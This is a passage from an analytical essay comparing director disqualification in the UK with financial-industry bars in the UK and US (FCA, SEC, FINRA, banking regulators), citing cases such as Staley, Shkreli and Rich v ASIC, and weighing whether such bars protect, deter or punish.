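The offender is personally liable for every debt the company incurs while they help manage it, including debts from honest trading, and a creditor can pursue them for the full amount. A disqualified person who runs a business well for two years and then loses a major customer could lose their home. The threat should therefore deter even people who are confident they will not misbehave again, provided they have assets to lose.

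Since October 2015, the Secretary of State has also been able to ask the court for a compensation order against a disqualified director whose unfit conduct caused loss to creditors. The company must have become insolvent or been dissolved, and the application must come within two years of the disqualification. When setting the amount, the court considers the loss, the nature of the conduct and anything the director has already paid. The money can go to particular creditors or into the company's assets. Directors can also settle by giving a compensation undertaking.

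The government has rarely taken these cases as far as a judgment. The first it brought was *The Secretary of State for Business, Energy And Industrial Strategy v Eagling*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2023) counted only two reported decisions in almost eight years. In the second, the High Court held that a director may have to compensate creditors for negligence or recklessness as well as fraud. The director, Mr Barnsby, had little money, but the court did not think this made an order inappropriate, according to Mishcon de Reya, another law firm.

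The number of compensation orders seems to be low partly because the agency uses them as a fallback when nobody else is pursuing the director. In the Covid cases, it sought no order against Mr A because the insolvency practitioner was already trying to recover the money, and none against Mr B or Mr C because the practitioner had recovered some from each of them.

### The 2026 consultation

In March 2026, the government began consulting on 11 changes to the way it deals with misconduct in companies. It believes the present system works but admits that cases take a long time and that the choice is often between full disqualification and nothing. It also admits that it has limited evidence that the system deters anyone, because few directors know about it. People the agency interviewed for its research also thought that well-known figures from large companies escape while directors of small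 ones do not.

The most drastic proposal concerns companies that a court closes in the public interest, for example because they defraud customers. At present, the directors can start another company during the two years or so that the agency takes to disqualify them. Under the proposal, the court would have to impose a five-year ban on every director the Secretary of State identifies, without examining what each one did. The government argues that directors must be responsible for the harm a company causes because they control it.

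This goes too far as a general rule, because one director can deceive the others, as in the earlier example of falsified accounts. Under the proposed safeguards, the Secretary of State could leave a director's name out, and directors could appeal on narrow grounds. The proposal could also be too lenient, because disqualifications after these closures now average nine years. The agency could still investigate and ask for more than five, but it would have less reason to spend money on this if the worst directors were already barred for five years.

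Another proposal would allow directors to be disqualified for up to five years after a single conviction for failing to give HMRC a security. A security is a deposit that HMRC can demand when it doubts that a business will pay its tax. At present, the court that convicts a director of this crime cannot disqualify them for it. The government describes a company that kept trading after its three directors were convicted, with over £200,000 of tax unpaid. Two of the directors set up a second company with a similar name, which now owes £40,000.

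The government also proposes that the Secretary of State, rather than a court, should decide whether to disqualify a director, who could then appeal to a tribunal. The American trend has been the opposite since *Jarkesy*, which requires the SEC to go to court for civil penalties. At the moment, the UK agency must start court proceedings if a director ignores its letters, even when the facts are not in dispute. Under the proposal, the disqualification would take effect after 42 days unless the director appealed. Appeals would be free to lodge, and each side would normally pay its own costs, so directors of small companies would feel less pressure to settle. However, directors could still delay disqualification by appealing.

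For less serious misconduct, the agency could restrict a director for three years instead of disqualifying them. A restricted director could keep running companies, but not as the only director or the only person able to sign for the bank account. Each company would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to keep its accounts and tax up to date. A director who broke the conditions would risk disqualification. The government is also considering letting directors avoid the restrictions once by taking a training course.

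The restrictions are aimed at careless directors, for whom review by a second person may be more useful than exclusion. They would do less to stop dishonest directors, who could appoint a friend willing to sign anything. The government reports growing evidence of people acting as front directors for organised crime. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Shake Up to Corporate Civil Enforcement Regime* (2026) warned that the plan could bring in many directors who would otherwise have avoided even a short disqualification. The government partly intends this, because it wants to act on misconduct that it now leaves alone.

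The remaining changes to disqualification are more technical. The agency would gain the power to demand information about directors of solvent companies before it brings a section 8 case. It would also have up to five years, instead of three, to bring complex cases under section 6, and witness statements would replace sworn affidavits.

Insolvency practitioners, whose reports start most cases, think the government has overlooked more basic problems with how evidence is gathered. *Consultation* (2026), a newsletter article from the Insolvency Practitioners Association, broadly supported the reforms but objected that three months is too short to prepare a good report. It also called for funding to investigate companies with no assets left, and for the agency to discuss reports with the people who wrote them. These criticisms have some merit, because faster decisions will not help much if the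 evidence is poor. According to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms*, the consultation drew 37 responses, and the government plans to publish its reply in spring 2027.

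## How are people excluded from finance and other regulated industries?

A director disqualified under the 1986 Act may still take a job that involves no management, and in finance some of those jobs give access to other people's savings. British financial regulators therefore require prior approval for senior roles and can issue prohibition orders against anyone, senior or junior.

### The fit and proper test

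A firm that wants to appoint a senior manager applies to the FCA or, for many top posts in banks and insurers, to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The regulator can approve the candidate only if it is satisfied that they are "fit and proper" for the post. The FCA Handbook divides the test into honesty, competence and financial soundness. To assess honesty, the regulator considers convictions, criticism by courts, dismissals from earlier jobs and how open the candidate has been with regulators. Competence depends on the job, so a good fund manager may be unfit to run a compliance department. Financial soundness concerns unpaid court debts and bankruptcy rather than wealth.

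In 2024, the FCA refused to authorise a small advice firm because its only proposed adviser, Mr Ashraf, had not demonstrated that he was fit and proper. The Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, supported the refusal, according to FIN's *Tribunal backs FCA refusal of authorisation application on fit and proper grounds*. The FCA did not have to prove that Ashraf was unfit.

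Most people in finance never face this examination. For example, an ordinary financial adviser at a larger firm needs only a certificate of fitness from the firm. The firm has a commercial reason to judge a successful salesman fit, so the second barrier matters most for jobs like these.

### Section 56 and the duty on firms

Under section 56 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, both the FCA and the PRA can now make prohibition orders. A regulator can limit an order to particular functions or to one regulated activity.

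Some orders bar a person only from particular roles. The FCA concluded that Tariq Carrimjee, who worked in investment management, had mishandled a risk of market abuse because he lacked competence. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Carrimjee v FCA*, the regulator prohibited him only from overseeing compliance and from being the person who reports suspected money laundering.

A person who breaks a prohibition order commits an offence punishable only by a fine, whereas a disqualified director who breaks a ban can be imprisoned. The weaker penalty probably matters less than it seems, because section 56 also requires authorised firms to take reasonable care that no prohibited person performs a function the order covers. The FCA's public register lists prohibited people, so a firm that hires one can hardly claim it didn't know. A client who loses money as a result may be able to sue the firm.

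Evading a ban is harder for a prohibited adviser than for a disqualified company director. The adviser needs a licensed firm, which could lose its own licence by helping him, whereas a director who runs a family firm through a cousin has nobody above him to object.

### What the Upper Tribunal can change

Before making a prohibition order, the regulator must send the person a warning notice under section 57 of the Act. If the regulator goes ahead after hearing the person's reply, it issues a decision notice, and the person can refer the case to the Upper Tribunal.

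The tribunal hears all the evidence for itself and makes its own findings of fact, according to a Court of Appeal judgment published by the National Archives. It can set the amount of a fine, but it cannot rewrite a prohibition order. If prohibition was a reasonable decision on the facts the tribunal has found, it must dismiss the challenge, even if the judge would have chosen something milder. Otherwise it sends the case back and directs the regulator to reconsider, according to another judgment from the National Archives. Carrimjee's narrow order resulted from such a reconsideration.

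In a 2026 case, the tribunal cut two people's fines but left their prohibitions in place, according to Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). It reduced the fine on Heather Dunne, a former pension transfer specialist, from £399,817 to £41,230, and the fine on Richard Fenech, who owned her firm, from £270,646 to £16,046.

People sometimes succeed in challenging a prohibition. In 2023, three people involved in commission payments at the private bank Julius Baer successfully challenged prohibitions that the FCA had based on a lack of integrity, according to One Essex Court's *Thomas Seiler, Louise Whitestone and Gustavo Raitzin v. Financial Conduct Authority* (2023). The FCA can also appeal when it loses, as it did in the case of a Mr Markou. It accused him of failing to supervise two mortgage advisers and of letting his firm arrange mortgages when he knew it had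 no professional indemnity insurance. The FCA lost at the tribunal but won in the Court of Appeal, which supported a prohibition from all regulated functions. The judges reduced the fine to £10,000 because the FCA had not proved every allegation, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA successfully appeals Upper Tribunal decision in Markou v Financial Conduct Authority* (2025).

### Jes Staley

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2019, the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had been Staley's client at JPMorgan. Barclays replied on 8 October with a letter that Staley had approved. It said the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015", as Outer Temple Chambers quotes it.

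Both statements were misleading. The FCA obtained hundreds of emails, including some in which Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), the two men were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015, and had indirect contact in 2016 and 2017.

In May 2023, the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,000 and ban him from senior posts. It found that he had acted recklessly, and so without integrity, by approving the letter. It also found that he had failed to be open with the regulator and to disclose what it would expect to know. Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which ruled against him on 26 June 2025 after a 14-day trial. The judge found that Staley knew the statements were inaccurate when he approved them and had a clear motive for playing down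 the friendship, according to *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), published by Fountain Court Chambers, the chambers of one of the FCA's lawyers. The tribunal reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92, but only because Barclays had since refused to give him some deferred shares.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) has barred Staley from performing "any senior management or significant influence function" in regulated finance since 23 July 2025. The FCA had never before sought to prohibit a current or former chief executive of one of Britain's four biggest banks, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA*.

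Nobody had to show that the letter cost customers any money. The tribunal reasoned that the FCA cannot see inside a bank for itself and has to rely on what senior managers tell it. This is a good reason to treat a misleading letter as more than a lapse in paperwork, because a chief executive who hides an embarrassing friendship might also hide a loss. The reasoning is less convincing as a prediction of what Staley would do, because he had a strong personal motive to mislead the FCA about Epstein and might have been candid about the bank's finances. However, the regulators had already fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, so misleading the FCA was his second serious failure of judgement at Barclays.

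The order probably does little to keep him out of senior posts, because he already needed approval for any new one and would hardly have got it after these findings. It does stop him from filling an unexpected vacancy while an application is pending, which the April 2026 rules might otherwise have allowed. But it came nearly six years after the letter, and he was still running Barclays for the first two of those years. The order may be most useful as a warning to other chief executives.

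In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and two other members of Congress asked why the Barclays board had apparently taken Staley at his word. The bank replied that he had misled it and that new information had emerged since its investigation, according to The News International's *US senator demands answers from Barclays over Jes Staley’s ties to Jeffrey* (2026). In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Former JPMorgan executive Staley says he shared confidential bank information with Epstein* (2026) reported that Staley had told a congressional committee he repeatedly shared confidential and market-sensitive bank information with Epstein. The prohibition order does not fit this conduct well, since many bankers below senior management also handle confidential information. An employer would still have to consider the tribunal's findings before certifying him for such a job.

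The FCA took a similar view of Crispin Odey, a hedge fund founder, deciding in 2025 that he had tried to frustrate his firm's disciplinary process over allegations of sexual harassment. The Upper Tribunal found that he lacked integrity and upheld his ban in September 2026, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban* (2026). He also failed to overturn a £1.8 million fine, as Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Crispin Odey loses appeal to overturn lifetime financial services ban*.

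### Prohibitions that follow a court case

The FCA had to build the case against Staley itself. In many other cases, it relies on a court's finding of dishonesty. Simon Morris, a lawyer at CMS, told Global Relay for *Why the City’s enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency* that the regulator will "almost" piggyback on a conviction and prohibit the person for the sake of good order. The FCA recently prohibited Daniel Pugh, Dharmendra Devji Solanki, and Alec and Robert Finch, a father and son who were executives at an insurance broker, after fraud convictions or civil court findings of dishonesty.

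People in this position have little room to dispute the findings against them. In *Allen v FCA* (2014), the Upper Tribunal refused to let Stephen Allen undermine a High Court finding that he had knowingly given false evidence. According to the decision, he had also given the regulator a partial copy of the High Court judgment that discredited someone else but left out the criticism of himself.

Prohibition can be slow even when a regulator can rely on a court's findings. In 2020, the High Court disqualified Howard Duckett as a director for ten years after finding that he had repeatedly lied on oath and fabricated evidence. Duckett was an approved senior manager and compliance officer at a finance firm, but he did not tell the FCA about the disqualification. The FCA prohibited him six years later. Routinely comparing its register with the register of disqualified directors could have exposed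 him much sooner.

The FCA can prohibit people who have not been convicted of a crime or acted dishonestly. In March 2026, it prohibited Steven Hodgson and Paul Adams for giving people poor advice to give up valuable workplace pensions, including members of the British Steel scheme, according to CMS's *FCA* (2026). Customers lose as much through incompetence as through fraud, and an incompetent adviser may be more likely to repeat a mistake because he doesn't know he is making it.

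### SEC bars from the securities business

In the United States, several agencies divide the same work. The SEC can bar a person from working with brokers, dealers, investment advisers and some other kinds of securities firm. Unlike an officer-and-director bar, this industry bar covers junior staff, but it does not stop the person from running a public company in another industry, such as a carmaker.

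The SEC can bar someone who wilfully broke the securities laws, was convicted of certain crimes, or was ordered by a court not to break those laws again, but only if it finds that a bar is in the public interest. In the Sztrom and Navellier cases, the SEC started from the result of an earlier court case, much as the FCA does after a conviction. Until 2010, the SEC could generally bar a person only from the part of the business connected with the offence, so a dishonest broker could become an investment adviser. The Dodd-Frank Act of that year let the SEC bar someone from the related occupations in a single order.

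### FINRA's two procedures

Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates its own members under the SEC's supervision. Almost every American brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it. FINRA can bar a person from working for any member firm in any capacity.

In a disciplinary case, FINRA's staff file a complaint alleging, for example, that a broker stole from a client. A hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides whether the complaint is true and what the sanction should be. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a sanction that it considers "excessive or oppressive".

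FINRA can use an expedited proceeding to bar people who ignore its requests for information, without deciding whether they mistreated a client. Its rules require brokers to answer questions and hand over documents, and the duty continues for two years after they leave the business. If someone does not respond, FINRA sends a notice giving them 21 days to comply or ask for a hearing. If they do neither, FINRA suspends them, and the suspension becomes a bar three months after the notice unless they act before then.

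Tierney's *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* describes this process as looser, with more deferential SEC review. The "excessive or oppressive" limit does not apply to it. Tierney found that a large majority of FINRA's bars involve an alleged failure to provide information, but still defends them, partly because they protect FINRA's authority over its members.

FINRA is not a government agency and cannot issue subpoenas, so without the power to bar people who don't respond, a thief could defeat an investigation by ignoring FINRA's letters. As in Staley's case, the regulator excludes someone who made it harder to find out what happened. But silence is weaker evidence than a misleading letter. Some people who ignore FINRA are hiding a fraud, while others have changed careers and see no reason to reply. A mistaken bar does little harm to the second group unless they want to return to the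 industry.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling concerned a firm, so it does not settle whether FINRA can bar individual brokers in the same way.

### The three findings in banking

Under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a federal banking regulator can remove a person from a bank and prohibit them from working at others. The regulator must make three findings:

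1. **Misconduct:** the person broke a law or a regulator's order, followed an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty of loyalty or care to the bank.
2. **Effect:** the bank suffered or will probably suffer loss or other damage, the conduct did or could harm depositors' interests, or the person gained from it.
3. **Culpability:** the conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety and soundness.

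All three are necessary. A loan officer who carelessly approves bad loans may satisfy the first two, but one careless episode would not normally satisfy the third. The FCA could prohibit the same officer for incompetence alone.

Staley's conduct would also be a harder case under this test. Misleading a regulator would probably count as misconduct, and the tribunal found that he knew the statements were inaccurate, which points to personal dishonesty. The dispute would be over effect, because the regulator would have to prove either that he gained by keeping his job or that he damaged the bank's reputation. Under the British test, the only question is whether he is fit and proper.

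Once the order is in force, the person cannot take part in the affairs of any federally insured bank or credit union without the regulators' written consent. Anyone who knowingly violates the order can face five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, a far heavier penalty than the one for breaching a British prohibition order.

A conviction can exclude someone from American banking without any of these findings. Section 19 of the same Act forbids insured banks to employ people convicted of crimes of dishonesty unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation consents. The rule avoids delays like the one in Duckett's case, but it excluded people with old and minor convictions who posed little risk. Congress exempted many of them in 2022.

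### Martin Shkreli's ban from the drug industry

In most industries, no regulator approves senior staff, so a court that wants to exclude someone has to write the bar itself. In 2015, Martin Shkreli's company, later called Vyera, bought Daraprim, an old drug for a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems. He raised the price to $750 a tablet, more than 40 times the previous price. To keep out cheaper copies, the company restricted who could buy the drug, so that rivals could not get samples for testing, and limited their access to the active ingredient.

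The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states sued Shkreli under competition law. After a trial without a jury, Judge Denise Cote ruled in January 2022 that he had to pay $64.6 million. She also banned him for life from taking part, directly or indirectly, in the pharmaceutical industry.

Cote's reasons resemble the factors judges use for officer-and-director bars. Shkreli had designed the scheme, kept it going for years and put patients at risk. He showed no remorse and hoped to return to the industry. As the company's largest shareholder, he had also kept directing it while in prison for an unrelated securities fraud. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2024.

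The last fact is the best argument for such wide wording, because Shkreli had resigned as chief executive in 2015 and a ban on holding office would have left his real source of control untouched. In February 2022, a different judge barred him for life from being an officer or director of a public company, but that order would not have covered Vyera, which was private. Cote's ban does cover Vyera, but it also rules out harmless work, such as laboratory research for someone else's company, which is a drawback if he would have done any.

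The ban is hard to police. After his release in 2022, Shkreli helped start Druglike, which he presented as a drug-design software business. The FTC went back to court in January 2023, complaining that he had not given it the information it needed to decide whether Druglike broke the ban. In finance, a licensed employer would have had to consider that question before he started work.

### How the bars compare

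| Bar | Scope | Length | Who keeps the person out | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK prohibition order | One function, several, or all of regulated finance | Usually no end date | Licensed firms and the regulators | Apply to the regulator, then the tribunal |
| SEC industry bar | Securities firms of several kinds | Indefinite, often with a right to reapply after some years | Securities firms and the SEC | Apply for consent to return |
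| FINRA bar | Any job at a member firm | Indefinite | Member firms and FINRA | A firm applies to employ the person |
| US banking prohibition | Insured banks, credit unions and some related bodies | Indefinite | Banks, regulators and prosecutors | Written consent from the regulators |
| Shkreli's ban | The whole drug industry, in any capacity | Life | The FTC and the states, through the court | Ask the court to change its order |

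None of these bars covers every job in which a person could do similar harm. For example, a broker whom FINRA has barred may still be able to sell insurance. Within their own industries, the financial bars should be harder to evade than a disqualification because employers must help enforce them.

A British disqualification ends after 15 years at most, even if the person has not changed. The bars in the table generally last until somebody agrees to lift them, so the barred person has to argue for their return. For example, Anthony George, a financial and mortgage adviser, has been under a prohibition order since 2021. The FCA has refused to lift it, and he is challenging the refusal in the Upper Tribunal, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA refuses to lift ban on IFA as case goes to* (2026).

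A full ban prevents an applicant like George from gathering the most convincing evidence that he can now be trusted with clients, which would be several years of treating clients well. He can offer training certificates, references from other work and an apology, but a dishonest person could produce these too. A narrow order such as Carrimjee's is easier to recover from because the person can build a record in the jobs that remain open.

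## Is the purpose of a bar to protect, to deter or to punish?

If the FCA prohibits people only to protect customers, it should let Anthony George return once customers would be safe with him. If it also wants to deter other advisers or punish him, it could have a reason to keep him out after he is no longer dangerous. Judges and scholars disagree about which of these purposes a bar serves. Their answers affect how long a bar lasts and what protections the defendant has in court.

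### Incapacitation as an effect and as a purpose

Thomas thinks prosecutors should spend less effort on reforming criminal companies and more on taking away their chances to offend. A court can close a company, make it give up a line of business or force it to sell a factory. He argues such orders are easier to impose and monitor than changes to a company's internal controls. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *William Robert Thomas on Rehabilitating Corporate Retribution and Incapacitation*, he gives the example of a BP refinery in Texas where 30 people died in five incidents. BP spent about $2 billion on compliance reforms, which Thomas calls largely "window dressing". The refinery became much safer only after BP sold it to a competitor.

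BP had to sell the refinery because of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which had nothing to do with the site. The sale incapacitated BP there, but nobody forced the sale for that purpose.

Diamantis bases his reply to Thomas on this difference between effect and purpose. A judge might imprison a drug user to keep him away from drugs while he recovers. Prison incapacitates him, but the judge's purpose is rehabilitation. Under Diamantis's test, incapacitation is a purpose in its own right, rather than a means to another, only if the authorities would still impose the sanction when they could achieve deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation some other way.

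He doubts that authorities often punish companies to incapacitate them. Judges and prosecutors hardly ever mention that aim, and closing a business puts innocent employees out of work. He makes an exception for companies so corrupt that nobody can deter or reform them, because no other aim is achievable.

The point about employees matters less when the target is a person, because a large company can replace a barred director and keep its staff. Authorities therefore have less reason to avoid incapacitation as an aim when they bar people than when they punish companies. The exception is small firms that depend on one director.

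### Testing a fixed-term ban

Diamantis thinks time limits "make no sense" if the aim is incapacitation, because a company dangerous enough to restrain should stay restrained. If the same were true of people, incapacitation could not be the purpose of any British disqualification, since none lasts longer than 15 years.

This goes too far, because people can become less dangerous as they age or learn from a failure, and a bar deprives the public of any good work they would have done. An authority that cared only about preventing harm could sensibly end a bar once the remaining danger was too small to justify that loss. But it would have to either set the bar's length by estimating when that would happen or reassess the person later.

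English judges can disqualify directors and still let them run a particular company. Westmid Packing Services, an industrial packing company in the West Midlands, collapsed in 1991 after Sidney Griffiths, who controlled it, had used its money for his other businesses. Two fellow directors, Roy Conway and John Wassell, had trusted him and failed to keep themselves informed about its finances. In 1997, a judge disqualified Griffiths for nine years and the other two for two years, the minimum. At the same hearing, he gave Conway and Wassell permission to run the company that had bought Westmid's business. They had been running it successfully for more than five years.

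If a fine had already given other directors enough warning, it is hard to see why anyone would still have wanted to disqualify Conway and Wassell, since the judge trusted them to carry on the same business. He disqualified them because section 6 required him to once he had found them unfit.

In *Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry v Griffiths & Ors* (1997), usually known as *Re Westmid Packing*, the England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that a court must sometimes disqualify a director who is "no longer a danger to the public at all", to deter that director and others. Earlier judges had denied that disqualification was a punishment, but the court thought that fixing its length was "little different from any sentencing exercise". It said a judge should start with a period that fits the gravity of the conduct and then allow for mitigating factors, which may include the director's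 age, health and willingness to admit fault.

The court also told judges to set the length of a bar without considering whether the director is likely to get permission to act despite it. This is sensible if the length measures blame. A judge who wanted only to limit danger would consider length and permission together, because permission changes what the director can do.

Delay makes the mismatch worse. Judges could not suspend a director while a case was pending, so he could keep running companies when he was most dangerous and be disqualified after he had improved.

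### Testing a lifetime ban and a ban on a retired man

A lifetime ban passes Diamantis's test more easily. The SEC let Ratilal Patel pay a smaller fine in exchange for accepting one, which suggests that it valued keeping him out more than the extra money. His case is not conclusive, because a lifetime ban is also a better warning to other executives. Martin Shkreli's ban from the drug industry is a clearer example. He had kept directing his company from prison, so Judge Cote had good reason to think that punishment alone would not stop him. Shkreli's case is close to the exception that Diamantis makes for companies beyond reform.

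A ban prevents much less when the person has already retired. Stuart Creggy was a retired solicitor of 68 with leukaemia when he pleaded guilty to money laundering. He had let a client company bank £916,750 in his firm's account, although he suspected that the money came from crime. He told the judge that he did not want any new directorships and offered to promise not to take one. The judge still disqualified him for seven years, but said he was not sure the length mattered much.

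In *Creggy, R v* (2008), the England and Wales Court of Appeal upheld Creggy's seven-year ban as a way of protecting the public. The court had some grounds for this, since he also had convictions in New York for helping to cover up other people's share-dealing offences, and he could have changed his mind about retiring. A court order is also more reliable than his promise, because breaking it is a crime. But the court took the ban's length from the bracket for serious cases, without asking how long a gravely ill man would remain a threat.

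Creggy still managed private companies that held his property, so he was not fully retired. His lawyer argued that nobody had ever criticised how he ran them, but the judges replied that one purpose of disqualification was to make him manage his assets without limited liability. A bar would not have that effect on someone with no companies. As Tierney points out, a bar also does little to deter people near retirement, since they have few working years to lose. For someone who has stopped working entirely, the main effects of a bar are disgrace and a warning to others.

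### Is disqualification a penalty?

English courts cite protection and deterrence together as purposes of disqualification. In *Amiss*, published by the National Archives, the judge thought disqualification should keep unfit people from being directors and raise the standard of other directors by example. In *Secretary of State for Business Enterprise & Regulatory Reform v Sullman* (2008), the judge relied on both protecting the public and deterring other directors, according to Maitland Chambers.

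The law still classes disqualification as civil, which makes it easier to impose. In *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Carr & Ors*, a criminal court had acquitted a director, but the government could still accuse him of deliberate dishonesty and seek to disqualify him because it had to meet only the civil standard of proof. Fiona Tolmie sees a "penal element" in disqualification and asks how far directors should have the same protections as people on trial for a crime. Her question is fair, since the Court of Appeal itself compares the process to sentencing.

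In 2004, the High Court of Australia had to decide whether disqualifying directors is a penalty. John Rich and Mark Silbermann had been directors of One.Tel, a failed telephone company. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, wanted the court to disqualify them and make them pay One.Tel $93 million, according to *John David Rich and Mark Alan Silbermann v ASIC* (2004), the High Court's public summary of the case. ASIC also wanted them to disclose documents before the trial. The two men relied on penalty privilege, an old rule that a defendant need not help the other side prove a case that could end in a penalty. ASIC argued that disqualification protects the public and so is not a penalty.

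A lower court had accepted this and called the power to disqualify "purely protective". In *Rich v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2004), five judges of the High Court of Australia rejected the idea that an order must be either protective or punitive. A prison sentence can protect society and punish the prisoner, and a disqualification can also do both. A court that removes people from office for wrongdoing and forbids them to hold another imposes a penalty, even if it has other aims too. Rich and Silbermann therefore did not have to disclose the documents.

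A sixth judge, Michael McHugh, agreed and added a better test than Diamantis's objection to time limits. If disqualification were purely protective, he reasoned, the court would ask only whether the defendant was fit to manage companies now and, if not, when he would be. The proper order would probably be an indefinite ban, which the defendant could end by showing that he was now fit. An Australian judge had made a similar order in 2001, disqualifying some directors for life but letting them apply to change the order after five years. But judges almost always chose a fixed period. They considered the losses, the defendant's remorse and the hardship he would suffer, and did not claim that he would be safe by the end of the ban.

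Under McHugh's test, the indefinite bars in finance look more protective than disqualification, because the barred person has to persuade someone that lifting the bar is safe.

The Australian government responded to *Rich* in 2007, according to Murrays Legal's *Penalty privilege* (2017), and Parliament removed penalty privilege in disqualification cases. Judges continued to use disqualification as a deterrent after the ruling. Corporate Law and Governance's *Australia* (2010) describes a case in which the Federal Court disqualified a director of a listed company for ten years and stressed the need to deter him personally.

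### Time limits and proportionality in the United States

In American courts, whether a bar counts as a "penalty" has also had practical consequences. In *Wright v. SEC* (1940), the Second Circuit decided that the SEC did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt before imposing a bar, because the bar was a means of protecting investors. Later courts turned this into a general rule that bars must be "remedial" rather than "penal".

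The label can also determine how long the SEC has to act. In *Johnson v. SEC* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a six-month suspension of a brokerage supervisor was a penalty, because the SEC had based it on her past failure to supervise an employee and had not shown that she was currently a danger. That meant a five-year time limit applied, and the SEC had missed it. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court applied the same limit to orders to hand over illegal profits, partly because it regarded any sanction meant to deter lawbreaking as a punishment. On that reasoning, almost every bar would be a penalty. In 2021, Congress gave the SEC ten years to ask a court for a bar, so the label now matters less for time limits.

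FINRA barred a broker named John Saad for claiming false expenses from his employer. When his case reached the appeals court in Washington in 2017, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that *Kokesh* had undermined the old view of bars as remedial. He thought FINRA and the SEC would have to explain why such a severe penalty suited the facts of each case. His colleague Patricia Millett compared Saad's bar to "ordering the fox out of the henhouse" and thought a bar could be remedial.

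The SEC reconsidered and kept the bar. It reasoned that someone willing to deceive his employer for money might do the same to investors, and the court accepted this in 2020.

Tierney, who worked in government on the SEC's 2019 decision to keep the bar, finds a flaw in Kavanaugh's argument. If FINRA may impose only remedial sanctions and every bar is punitive, FINRA could not bar anyone, however well it explained itself. He adds that the SEC already had to consider proportionality, because the statute lets it cancel a sanction that is "excessive or oppressive". He is right that whether a bar is excessive is a better question than whether it is a punishment, because even a purely protective bar can be excessive if it covers jobs in which the person poses no danger.

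### Jones on fear

Jones supports bars mainly because she thinks fines have failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $550 million, Citigroup $285 million and Bank of America $150 million to settle SEC cases. Shareholders and insurers pay most of such settlements, and large banks had kept offending despite earlier ones. Jones thinks fining executives personally would not solve the problem, because many could not pay a comparable sum and wealthy directors would refuse to serve unless someone else agreed to cover the cost.

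Nobody can insure against a bar. Luis Aguilar, then an SEC commissioner, said in 2012 that it was among the sanctions defendants feared most, judging by how hard they fought it. Jones also cites psychological research suggesting that moderate penalties can work better than harsh ones. People who obey under a mild threat tend to persuade themselves that obeying was right, while people who obey under a severe threat may stop when nobody is watching. She therefore recommends temporary bars for most offenders and permanent ones for the worst. She also values bars for keeping fraudulent or incompetent directors from doing more harm.

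Aguilar's evidence comes from people the SEC had already caught. Their resistance shows that a bar hurts, but not that executives think about it when deciding whether to falsify accounts. The British government believes that few directors know much about disqualification. The threat is also remote for outside directors, the people Jones most wants to reach. During one three-year period, the SEC brought cases against over 3,000 defendants, fewer than a dozen of them outside directors. Jones wants the SEC to seek more bars, which would make the threat more credible, but her evidence does not show how many frauds this would prevent.

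Jones uses the case of Martha Stewart, the founder of a media company, to show that a bar need not destroy a career. Stewart accepted a five-year bar after an insider trading case. She stayed at her company in posts that the bar did not cover, remained its controlling shareholder, and rejoined the board when the bar ended. But if Stewart lost so little, other founders have little reason to fear a bar. The bar also did little to incapacitate her, because a controlling shareholder can influence a company without sitting on its board. Jones accepts that Stewart was unusual, and Jones's argument is more convincing for hired managers, who can lose their position and their influence together.

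### Tierney on the driver's licence

Tierney thinks it is a "category error" to treat industry bars as punishment. He argues that the Securities Exchange Act does not use the concept of punishment, and that a bar controls access to a job in which people handle other people's money. He compares a bar to taking away a drunk driver's licence, which mostly serves to keep the driver off the road, whereas the fine and the jail term punish him.

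He accepts that bars also deter, but denies that this makes them punitive. On this point he seems right and *Kokesh* wrong. A government can discourage harmful conduct without wanting anyone to suffer, as it does when it taxes pollution.

His comparison with driving bans is of limited help, because McHugh used it to argue the opposite, that disqualifying someone from driving for a fixed period was plainly a punishment. Which of them is right depends on how the ban ends. The ban is mainly protective if the driver must show that he has stopped drinking before he gets his licence back. If he gets it back after 12 months whether or not he still drinks, the length of the ban has little to do with safety.

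FINRA's bars for ignoring information requests are the hardest for Tierney to describe as purely protective. He compares them to the gangster Al Capone's conviction for tax evasion, when prosecutors could not prove his more serious crimes. A severe penalty for something easy to prove can make up for the low chance of detecting other misconduct. This may be good policy, but it means some brokers lose their careers because other brokers are hard to catch. Tierney admits this could seem unfair. He also thinks a regulator may need evidence of future risk to justify a bar by incapacitation alone.

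The strongest answer to him is the Australian judges' argument in *Rich* that the regulator's aim does not change what the order does to the person. Someone who could lose a career because of past wrongdoing needs a fair chance to contest the accusation, even if the regulator wants only to protect investors.

### Which features fit incapacitation?

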